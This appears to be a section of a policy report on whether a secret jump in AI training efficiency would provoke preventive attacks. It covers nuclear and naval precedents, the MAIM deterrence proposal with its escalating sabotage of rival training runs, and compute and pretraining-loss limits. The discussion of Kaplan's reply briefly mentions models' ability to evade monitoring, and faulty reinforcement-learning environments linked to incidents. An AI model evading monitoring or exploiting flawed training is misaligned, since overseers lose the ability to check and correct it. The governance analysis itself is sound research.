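*Peaceful Uncertainty* gives a reason to expect fewer attacks. Most models of the commitment problem assume that states know a shift in power is coming. In this paper's model, states have to estimate shifts from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than in the standard models. A government that judged a rival by its published AI models would see steady progress and have little reason to attack.

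Uncertainty can therefore prevent a first strike or prompt one. A rival that doesn't suspect a jump won't strike, though it may find out too late to defend itself. But rivals that have been surprised before may suspect a jump whenever a competitor is quiet.

### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States had the only atomic bombs from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The American military advantage was smaller than this monopoly suggests, even though no capability ratio could be larger. The stockpile held about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. Bombers would have had to carry them from bases abroad past Soviet air defences, while the Soviet army threatened to overrun much of Western Europe.

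American leaders got little out of their atomic monopoly. In 1946 they proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working. Soviet leaders refused. They would have had to admit inspectors and stop their own programme first, and trust the Americans to disarm later. The side that was ahead could not credibly promise to disarm. In July 1948, after the Soviet Union had cut off the land routes to West Berlin, the United States sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, to Britain. The Soviet Union kept up the blockade for another ten months.

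The United States and the Soviet Union could each conceivably have attacked the other after the atomic bomb gave the United States a sudden lead, but neither did. The Soviet Union had no means of reaching American weapons factories, and its leaders instead relied on spies and a crash programme of their own. This fits the rule that a state with little chance of winning a war loses too little by waiting to justify an attack.

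The United States might have attacked before its nuclear monopoly ended, but American leaders misjudged how soon that would be. In August 1949, days before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still estimated that the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. A government that believes it has four years left feels little pressure to act, so the motive for a preventive war was weakest when such a war would have been least dangerous to the United States.

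The idea of striking first came up again after the American nuclear monopoly ended. Powell quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely would lead to war or some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether duty required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". Eisenhower never started that war. Powell treats his reasoning as a separate commitment problem, in which a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence indefinitely, even if power isn't shifting.

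The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, six to twelve times as long as the four-to-eight-month lag that researchers usually measure between AI developers. If it did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union, a few months' lead in AI may not bring dominance either. But a leader in AI might have less destructive options. American leaders could not have stopped the Soviet bomb without a very large war, while an AI developer that could disable a rival's training runs without killing anyone would have less reason to hold back. The case also concerns one government at one moment, and other leaders might have used the same monopoly differently.

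### HMS Dreadnought and the naval race

The British battleship HMS Dreadnought resembles an efficiency jump more closely. It was only somewhat larger than its predecessors, but it carried ten of the heaviest guns instead of the usual four, and its steam turbines made it faster. The Royal Navy started building it in October 1905 and put it into service in December 1906. Every older battleship became second-rate.

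Germany's first equivalent, the Nassau, entered service in October 1909, so the diffusion lag was 34 months. German builders started almost 22 months after the British and took 26 months to finish, compared with 14 for the British. Slower building therefore accounted for about a third of the lag, much as training time delays an AI follower. The Nassau also had slightly smaller guns and an older type of engine.

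Secrecy could not have preserved Britain's lead for long, because other navies were close to the same idea. Japan had started a battleship with only heavy guns some months before Britain did, but ran short of the guns and fitted a mix of sizes instead. The American navy was working on a similar design. Within five years, newer ships outclassed the Dreadnought.

Britain could not do much with the advantage at first, because it had only one ship of the new type. The new type also reduced the value of older battleships, of which Britain had far more than Germany. History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War* describes the change as a new chance to catch up for Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral in charge of Germany's building programme. Britain kept its lead by building more ships. When war broke out in 1914, it had 20 dreadnoughts to Germany's 13 by History of War's count,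 a ratio of about one and a half to one. An article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online gives Britain 22.

*Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) traces the naval race to the German navy laws of 1898 and 1900, not to the ship. But German leaders' decision to respond to the new type of ship brought the rivalry into the open between 1905 and 1908.

No country attacked another over the Dreadnought. Admiral John Fisher, who had championed the ship, suggested to King Edward VII that the navy should destroy the German fleet in harbour, as it had dealt with Denmark's at Copenhagen in 1807. The king told him he must be mad. Tirpitz had feared such an attack and expected Germany to pass through a "danger zone" until its fleet was strong enough to deter Britain. War came eight years after the Dreadnought, but it began over Serbia, and German leaders were most worried by Russia's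 growth.

In 1909 British ministers wrongly came to believe that German shipyards were secretly working ahead of their published schedule. This suspicion contributed to the government's decision to order eight dreadnoughts that year, when some ministers had wanted four. Britain could respond by building more because ships took at least a year to finish and anyone could eventually count them. If a more efficient algorithm could spread through a company's chips in weeks, a government acting on suspicion would have less use for that slow and fairly safe response.

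None of the theories in the table quite covers the case where a leader's own invention narrows its lead. Something similar could happen in AI if a new method made many of today's chips less useful, or let developers train excellent models on very few of them. The leaders would then lose part of the advantage they had paid for.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attempts to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons provide the largest set of cases in which governments decided whether to strike first. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons, and describes others that governments planned or discussed and then dropped.

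| Date | Attacker and target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies, heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | First raid failed; later bombing cost a few months' production |
| 1981 | Israel, Osiraq reactor in Iraq | Reactor destroyed |
| 1991 | United States, several sites in Iraq | Some badly damaged; others unknown to the attackers and untouched |
| 2007 | Israel, al Kibar reactor in Syria | Reactor heavily damaged before it began operating |
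| Early 1960s | United States, China | Considered and dropped; China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Considered and dropped; China already had the bomb |
| 1982–87 | India, Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | Considered several times and dropped |
| 1994 | United States, North Korea | Considered; the two countries reached a temporary agreement |

In most of these cases the stronger state considered attacking a weaker, rising one, as Copeland's theory would lead us to expect. The lead at stake was usually very large, since one side had nuclear weapons or far better conventional forces. It also lasted for years, because a bomb programme is slow. Even so, most of the attacks took place during existing wars, and Fuhrmann counts only a handful outside them.

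*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examined why states attack some nuclear programs and not others. It covered the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. An attack was much more likely if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, or if the potential attacker believed the other state might use its weapons or become aggressive in other ways. In 2020, another team reran the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the pattern would hold in new cases.

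More surprisingly, the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough.

Some individual decisions seem to contradict this. Fuhrmann reports that American officials held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and that Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Kahuta. The Syrian reactor suggests how both can be true. In 2007 Israel's prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the air force could do so easily, but refused because he expected a severe political reaction. Israel, which the reactor threatened more, was willing to accept the risks and bombed it alone.

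The target matters too. Every state without nuclear weapons that came under attack was undemocratic, although several democracies also built the bomb or considered it. Israel could set back the Iraqi and Syrian programmes with one raid each because each depended on one main facility. Larger programmes were harder to stop, and attackers couldn't hit sites they didn't know about.

Waltz, as Fuhrmann quotes him, thought that attacks on states which have or may have nuclear weapons "are hard to imagine", but the Soviet Union planned one against China in 1969. Neither superpower attacked China, before or after it had the bomb. The American and Soviet decisions not to attack are probably the closest precedents for rivalry in AI between the United States and China, and in both cases the stronger power let its rival catch up.

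Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007 worked. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because they often missed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. The attacks that caused real delay came long before the threat was imminent, when an attack has the weakest legal justification and draws the most criticism.

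Kreps and Fuhrmann warned in 2011 that many of the conditions behind past successful strikes were missing in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025, and the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had seen no attempt to repair the sites by late October. But Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the June 2025 bombing, and the agency hasn't been able to verify the stock since. According to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), experts think Iran may still have enough for up to ten bombs after further processing.

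The attackers also lost track of part of the programme. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that 17 months later the IAEA still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

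An attack on an AI programme would be like the Iranian case in some ways and harder in others. Destroying a data centre would deprive its owner of a great deal of compute, but the company would still have the efficient method and could use it on its remaining chips. The attack would also provoke the rival and give it a strong reason to hide its work. The most effective raids came years before the target could have built a bomb, while an efficiency gain that takes weeks would not give such early warning.

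## Can rivals deter a breakthrough they cannot see?

Deterrence means threatening an attack in advance so that a rival never makes the attempt. If a state has to bomb the rival's programme, deterrence has already failed. The best-known plan of this kind for AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI.

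Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. MAD threatens punishment after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state that sees a rival bidding for sole dominance in AI sabotages the project before it can succeed. If every state expects this, none should think the bid is worth making.

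Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states already have the motive and the means to stop a rival's superintelligence project. A rival with sole control of superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and a rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Other states could stop the project because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings too large and too hot to hide underground easily, and because most AI companies have weak security.

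The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, starting with spying. Next, states might bribe or blackmail employees to tamper with training data, or covertly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, they could openly hack the power plants and cooling systems that data centres need, and then fire missiles at the data centres. Finally, they would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would show the rival how worried the attacker was while there was still time to negotiate.

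The plan also calls for states to leave their AI projects open to attack. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and avoid defending them so heavily that rivals felt threatened. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar reasoning in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences.

Deterrence assumes that a state can tell a rival's bid for dominance from ordinary AI work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to do so by watching data centres and chips, by spying and eventually by inspection, but they acknowledge that algorithms are less tangible than hardware.

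Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built artificial superintelligence, or ASI (70 percent). The second is that China would then respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (60 percent), and the third is that the United States would back down to avoid a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25 percent that all three hold.

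Delaney's first figure assumes that AI will advance over months or years, which would give China time to notice. He grants that a large algorithmic breakthrough could catch China off guard, but thinks such a breakthrough would be surprising because progress has been fairly steady. If a secret breakthrough halved the chance that China saw the danger in time, the overall figure would fall to about 13 percent.

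### What a rival can watch

Satellites can show a new data centre, but they would not show that a company was getting five times as much from the chips it already owned. Jason Ross Arnold raises this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that MAIM relies too much on compute, chips and data centres, when new algorithms, new network designs and better ways of learning from data could matter as much.

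Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1. He quotes a report that R1 surprised many American AI developers and, by their own account, senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations. DeepSeek was publishing its methods at the time, so American intelligence seems to have missed something it could have read. A company that kept its methods secret would be harder to follow. But R1 only caught up with a model OpenAI had announced four months earlier, so missing it did the United States little harm. A surprise from a developer that was already level with the leaders would be more serious.

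Arnold adds that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, many at several sites, and that Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. A state could also spread false information to make its AI look less capable than it is. AI-assisted inspection might help, but the tools don't exist yet.

Spies could detect a breakthrough that satellites would miss. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks a state with a few spies in its adversary's leading project would have a decent idea of that project's abilities and plans. But the state has to choose the right project, and few governments would have put their best spies in DeepSeek in 2024.

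### Missed jumps and false alarms

A state that can't see a rival's progress clearly may miss a real breakthrough or attack when there hasn't been one. In Arnold's examples, American spies might fail to notice that China had adopted a powerful new model design, or American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence.

If dangerous jumps are rare, most alarms will be false even when the intelligence is good. Suppose a rival has a 2 percent chance of making such a jump in any three-month period, and an intelligence service detects 80 percent of real jumps but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of the periods without one. Over 1,000 periods, the service would detect 16 of the 20 jumps and raise 49 false alarms in the other 980 periods. Only 16 of its 65 alarms, about a quarter, would be real.

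A government might act on such an alarm anyway. In the earlier example of two states dividing a territory, the declining state went to war only if it thought its rival was more than 50 percent likely to be secretly rising. When an attack did each side a fifth as much damage, that threshold fell to about 7 percent. If the alarm had a 25 percent chance of being real, the government would therefore reject war but choose sabotage that did this little damage, and three times out of four the rival it sabotaged would not have been secretly rising.

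Each side can also infer that the other might attack on suspicion. Arnold describes the resulting spiral, in which a state that expects an attack decides to strike first, and its rival, expecting that, tries to strike even sooner.

### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. In their view, frightened states would attack one another anyway, and MAIM would at least give them agreed warnings, smaller steps to take before large ones, and a reason to accept inspections.

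That is a good reason to prefer MAIM to having no rules, but it doesn't show that the threat would deter a hidden jump. A threat changes what a developer does only if going ahead makes an attack more likely than holding back. Let *h* be the chance of sabotage if the developer goes ahead, *f* the chance if it holds back, *L* what it would lose through sabotage, and *G* what it expects to gain from the jump. The threat works if

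(*h* − *f*) × *L* > *G*

Suppose a developer would lose 50 from sabotage and gain 20 from a jump in algorithmic efficiency. If rivals can see well, the chance of sabotage might be 80% if the developer makes the jump and 5% if it doesn't. Holding back then reduces its expected loss by 37.5, more than the jump is worth, so it holds back. If the jump is hard to see, the chance of sabotage after a jump might fall to 30%, and nervous rivals might raise the chance without one to 10%. Holding back then reduces the expected loss by only 10, so the developer goes ahead. False alarms weaken the threat because a developer that expects sabotage whatever it does gains less by holding back.

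Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs with no human involvement. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, objects that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections it would take months to years.

Human researchers working with AI assistants could find a method that improves efficiency fivefold without recursion, and so without crossing the line. Recursion would also be hard to see from outside, because a data centre full of AIs doing research looks much like one full of AIs answering customers. Delaney adds that the line is blurred, so a state could approach it in small steps that never quite justified an attack. A rival can respond only once it finds out, so if superintelligence takes eight months and the rival learns of the project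 after six, it has two months to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vague red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. But a vague threat can work when the offence is as obvious as a national power cut, and a new training method is not obvious to rivals.

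Critics also object that covert sabotage can't deter, because the victim may not know who did it. The reply is that a ruined project is a setback whoever ruined it, but this only works as deterrence if the victim recognises the sabotage. If hackers quietly spoil a training run, as the lower rungs of the ladder suggest, the company may think its new method failed. The sabotage then slows the company's work without warning it to stop.

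The best argument that MAIM works against a hidden jump is that even a highly efficient algorithm needs chips, which rivals can find and attack. If a method makes every chip *m* times as productive, rivals have to disable a share 1 − 1/*m* of the chips to cancel the gain. That is 17 percent for a routine 1.2-fold gain, half for a doubling and 80 percent for a fivefold jump. But disabling 80 percent of a large company's chips would be an enormous and very public attack that would also harm many of its customers. Spoiling one training run would be much easier, provided the attacker knew which run used the new method.

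The reply therefore works for a push towards superintelligence that takes many months and needs a visible build-up, but it does not adequately address a sudden gain on hardware that is already running. Inspections could partly solve this problem if they covered algorithms as well as chips, but an inspector who understood the method well enough to judge it could probably copy it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats. RAND, an American research organisation, has published a strategy called AGI Rideout that aims to help the United States withstand a rival's advances.

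### When leaders would strike

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND studied what would make a government attack a rival over AI. According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, the four variables in their study are the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands the rival might make once it was stronger.

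Anthropic co-founder Clark quotes the main finding that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, leaders have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

By these measures, a private efficiency jump gives rivals mixed incentives to attack. The shift in power would be fast and might be large, and a cyberattack would be cheap. But the attack would probably be ineffective, because the victim would still have its method. Whether rivals expected the lead to last would depend on how quickly they thought they could copy the method.

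*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) judges that war is unlikely, but finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. MAIM is mostly about weaker states sabotaging the leader, whereas this finding points to the danger that the leader attacks them.

An efficiency jump probably makes that danger worse, because only the developer that made the jump is sure it happened. That developer knows how large its lead is and can guess how long it will last, while its rivals are still trying to find out whether it has one. If its government wants to keep the lead, the government can sabotage rivals before they know they are behind. It still has to judge how close they are, but their public models help with that.

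Leaders' beliefs matter a great deal in this account, so their advisers face a dilemma. Clark points out that telling officials how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but that keeping them uninformed is also dangerous. Exercises at RAND support the first worry. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) asked participants how the American government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Advice also depended on how much time participants thought they had. People may be bolder in an exercise than in office, but a sudden jump would make real officials feel they had little time.

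RAND's more abstract game models lead to similar conclusions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding either decisive "wonder weapons" from an AI breakthrough or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable.

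More surprisingly, Root also finds that repeated play makes things worse. In the textbook version of the game, repetition helps, because each side can punish cheating later. That depends on seeing the cheating. Suppose each side earns 3 a round while both cooperate, a cheater earns 5 until its partner notices, and both earn 1 a round from then on. If cheating goes unnoticed for *k* rounds, cooperation pays only if

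δ^*k* ≥ 1/2

where δ is the value a player puts on the next round compared with this one. If the partner notices after one round, a δ of 0.5 is enough. If it takes ten rounds, δ has to be at least 0.93, so only very patient governments would cooperate. These textbook numbers aren't Root's, but they show how much secrecy costs.

Cooperation becomes possible in Root's final version, where the players also face shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to other groups. In another RAND model, each state decides whether to speed up based on the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived risks. A rumoured jump could therefore change a government's choice as much as a real one.

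### Fearon's doubts about the stakes

Fearon's theory explains why a declining state might attack, but he doubts that AI would give such a state much reason to. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear weapons turned conflict between major powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, which the side that cares more can win by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

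His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it has been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. By the same logic, a private fivefold gain in effective compute would give its owner little power to force another nuclear state to surrender something vital.

Fearon also expects threatened states to find ways around new defences. If missile defence became nearly perfect, they could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country the way traffickers smuggle drugs. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. To defeat an AI's predictions, a general could toss a coin to choose a line of attack.

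If he is right, a nuclear state could usually survive failing to notice a jump. But he allows exceptions. A state that could disable an enemy's military communications while protecting its own might gain a great deal in conventional fighting, at least for a while. That could decide a fight over territory that neither side thought worth a nuclear war. No one has been able to test his argument, either. Delaney puts the chance that a country with sole control of superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage above 50 percent, while a reader who had investigated the question replied that it was below 10 percent.

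Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same volume, points out that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong, so Fearon's argument can prevent an attack only if frightened governments accept it. Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals have. She argues that a faster and more transparent race might therefore be safer. A private efficiency jump would make the race faster without making it more transparent.

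### A jump seen early, a jump seen late, and a false alarm

Suppose a spy learns of the new method while the leader is still testing it on small models. This is MAIM's best case, because the rival has time to complain, threaten, and sabotage the first large training run. The rival could also steal the method, which would be simpler. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans build AGI first and then put it to better use, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. Stealing the method would not close a gap in chips, so a state with few chips would gain little from it. Delaney therefore thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage the leader.

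If the rival learns of the breakthrough only when the leader has a finished model running in many data centres, sabotage would achieve much less. The leader can keep spare copies of the model and use it to find and fix its own security holes. Rivals would have to destroy most of the leader's chips to cancel a large gain, and they could expect retaliation. They can still try to deter the leader from using its advantage, with nuclear weapons if they have them, and this older form of deterrence doesn't require anyone to see the breakthrough coming.

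In the third case there is no jump. A company stops publishing, or delays a release because of a bug, and a foreign government concludes that it is hiding something. The company would find it hard to prove otherwise without revealing its methods. If the government attacks, the company will probably protect its data centres and tighten its secrecy. But if a rival hardened its AI development and refused to be transparent or negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat that as confirmation of its hostile intentions. An innocent company that defended itself could therefore look guilty, and the next attack might be larger.

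Better intelligence helps in all three cases, though Delaney warns that it could backfire if a country learns how far ahead its rival is and becomes more frightened.

### Deterrence between companies

Mueller notes that most of his advice on preventing attacks between countries also applies to attacks between rival AI companies. Companies in the same country can probably see each other's progress better than states can, because their employees change jobs and gossip, but they are much less able to threaten each other.

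Sabotaging a competitor is a crime, so a company that openly threatened it would be giving prosecutors evidence, and a secret threat can't deter anyone. The company could instead threaten to complain to regulators, poach staff or start a price war, but none of these threats would reliably stop a competitor with a large secret lead.

Companies also need such threats less because they are subject to a government. Courts can enforce contracts between them, which eases the commitment problem. If one company's jump in efficiency threatened the others, they could appeal to the government, but this could work only if they had found out about the jump and officials wanted a balance of power.

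Deterrence between states is also more complicated when one country has several AI companies. If a foreign government crippled only the company it suspected of a breakthrough, the others would still have their chips and could hire the people who knew the method. To hold back the whole country, the government would have to attack all of the companies, which would look much more like an act of war.

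## Which safeguards still work after a jump?

Proposed safeguards against a breakthrough upsetting the balance include deterrence, limits on what developers do, outside inspection of their work, and sharing discoveries. To compare them, suppose one developer privately becomes five times more efficient on the chips it already has. A safeguard still works if it restrains that developer, or at least lets someone else find out in time to respond.

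### Limits on compute

Lawmakers have based thresholds on compute because it is easy to count. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumed that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law SB 53 set its threshold at 10^26.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less strict as training methods improve. A developer that gets five times as much from each operation can stay just under 10^26 operations and still train a model that used to need 5 × 10^26. To keep covering models of the same capability, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to 2 × 10^25. Ordinary progress has already had some of this effect. Going by the figures in 机器之心, most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, so some of the world's strongest models may fall below California's threshold, depending on what the law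 counts as training.

After one developer privately makes a fivefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, no single cap on training compute suits every developer. If the regulator leaves the cap alone, the developer with the new method can train a stronger model than the cap was meant to allow. If the regulator lowers it fivefold, rivals still using the old methods can only train models far weaker than their present ones. A hard cap also stops rivals from using more chips to make up for worse methods, which is their simplest remedy. If every developer trains at the cap, the one with the new method has exactly five times the effective compute of the others. A strict cap could therefore make a jump more decisive.

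The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes capping the share of compute that companies spend on research to make models more capable (Larsen and Dean, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish each purpose's share of compute after an outside auditor had checked the figures. They would then move compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. In the paper's example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the runaway phase of AI progress by a year.

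A fivefold gain would undo that cut. With the new method, 15 percent of the chips do the work that 75 percent did before, so the company would do slightly more research than it did before the cap. The cap still has some value, because without it the company would do more than four times as much research. It also slows the leader without slowing the spread of its method through gossip, job changes and theft. But rivals under the same cap would be only one-fifth as efficient until they got the method.

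Developers also gain more from cheating after a jump. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs verified accounts of compute, because the obvious way to evade any limit is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), on the website for *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, concede that their basic audit would not be reliable for companies under real pressure, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, then after a fivefold gain the hidden chips could do as much work as 30 percent of its compute could before.

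### What a lead in chips still buys

Export controls limit which chips a rival country can get. They don't stop it from using a more efficient method on chips it already has, but they can leave it far enough behind in computing power to offset the method's effect.

Parrack estimates how much a lead in compute would protect the United States. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, but its research may be only 1.9 times as fast, because research doesn't split perfectly into parallel pieces. That speedup is close to the square root of the compute ratio. By the same rule, if the Chinese company privately became five times more efficient, it would have 1.4 times the American company's effective compute and do research about 1.2 times as fast. The American company would lose its lead in speed but would not fall far behind.

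A compute lead is a larger buffer between countries than between developers. In Parrack's example, China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. China puts half its unit into research and the United States matches it, which leaves the Americans 8.5 units for running AI against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. If an algorithmic gain then makes China's compute five times as effective, each of its half-units does the work of 2.5. The United States has to use 2.5 units to keep up in research, which leaves it 6.5 for running AI against China's effective 2.5. Its advantage shrinks from 17 times to 2.6 times.

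If the American side makes the jump, the same nine-to-one ratio becomes 45 to one. Chip controls therefore protect a leader against surprise from behind but do nothing for the other side, so they aren't a safeguard for anyone who wants a balance between the two countries rather than an American lead. Their protection also depends on security. Parrack writes that China could close much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing models or copying algorithms, and that the companies are not on course to keep out a determined state.

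### Limits on how well a model predicts text

A limit on capability avoids the problem with compute because it applies to the result, however few chips produced it. The leading proposal uses pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text by assigning a probability to every possible token. Its score for each token is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average score over a large body of text the model has not seen, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is the same measure written as *e* raised to the power of the loss, which here is 2.

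Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed in November that developers use this measure to set shared limits. Developers would commit to not crossing a limit based on perplexity "and other measurements" until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). His example is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written-out reasoning. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

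A limit on loss still works after a jump in pretraining efficiency. A developer that becomes five times more efficient reaches the limit with a fifth of the compute, but then has to stop at the same loss as everyone else. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter called Tenobrus, who argues for limiting loss rather than compute because efficiency gains account for so much of the acceleration in AI research.

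Companies can't yet compare their losses, though. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company cuts the passage into 130 tokens, its loss per token is 0.92, and if the other cuts it into 170, its loss per token is 0.71. The second company would seem to be almost at a limit of 0.70, while the first would seem far from it. Measuring loss per word on a shared text would solve most of this problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could assemble such a text fairly easily.

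### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

A limit on loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), such a limit would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index of overall ability. OpenAI's move from ordinary models to reasoning models hardly changed the loss, so a regulator watching only the loss would have missed the clearest jump of recent years.

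A company can also easily make its model's loss look worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite, so it would escape any limit based on low loss. Auditors would notice that, but they might struggle with a company that had plausible reasons for changing how it splits text into tokens, or that trained its model on something other than next-token prediction.

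Finally, Kaplan worries that if only pretraining is limited, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to cause unintended behavior in models. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds Anthropic's point that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

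Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track the finished model's ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A score for the finished model would have caught o1 and o3. But a company that learned to run its existing model on a fifth of the chips could run five times as many copies on the same hardware, and the model's score would not change. Only the measure of research speed might detect this, and only if the company used the extra copies for AI research.

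### The stockpile behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues point out that a loss limit stops companies from training better models but not from looking for better methods, which they still have strong reasons to do. Methods they find but can't yet use accumulate. If efficiency keeps improving three- to sixfold a year, a limit that holds for one year leaves a stockpile of methods that would raise efficiency three- to sixfold, about the size of the jump in this test. Any company that broke the agreement could use its stockpile at once, and so could anyone who stole it.

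The stockpiles would also differ in size, and outsiders would not know by how much, because the companies' best public models would all be at the same limit. Such a regime could make developers look equal while the gap between them grew, and several jumps could happen at once when it ended.

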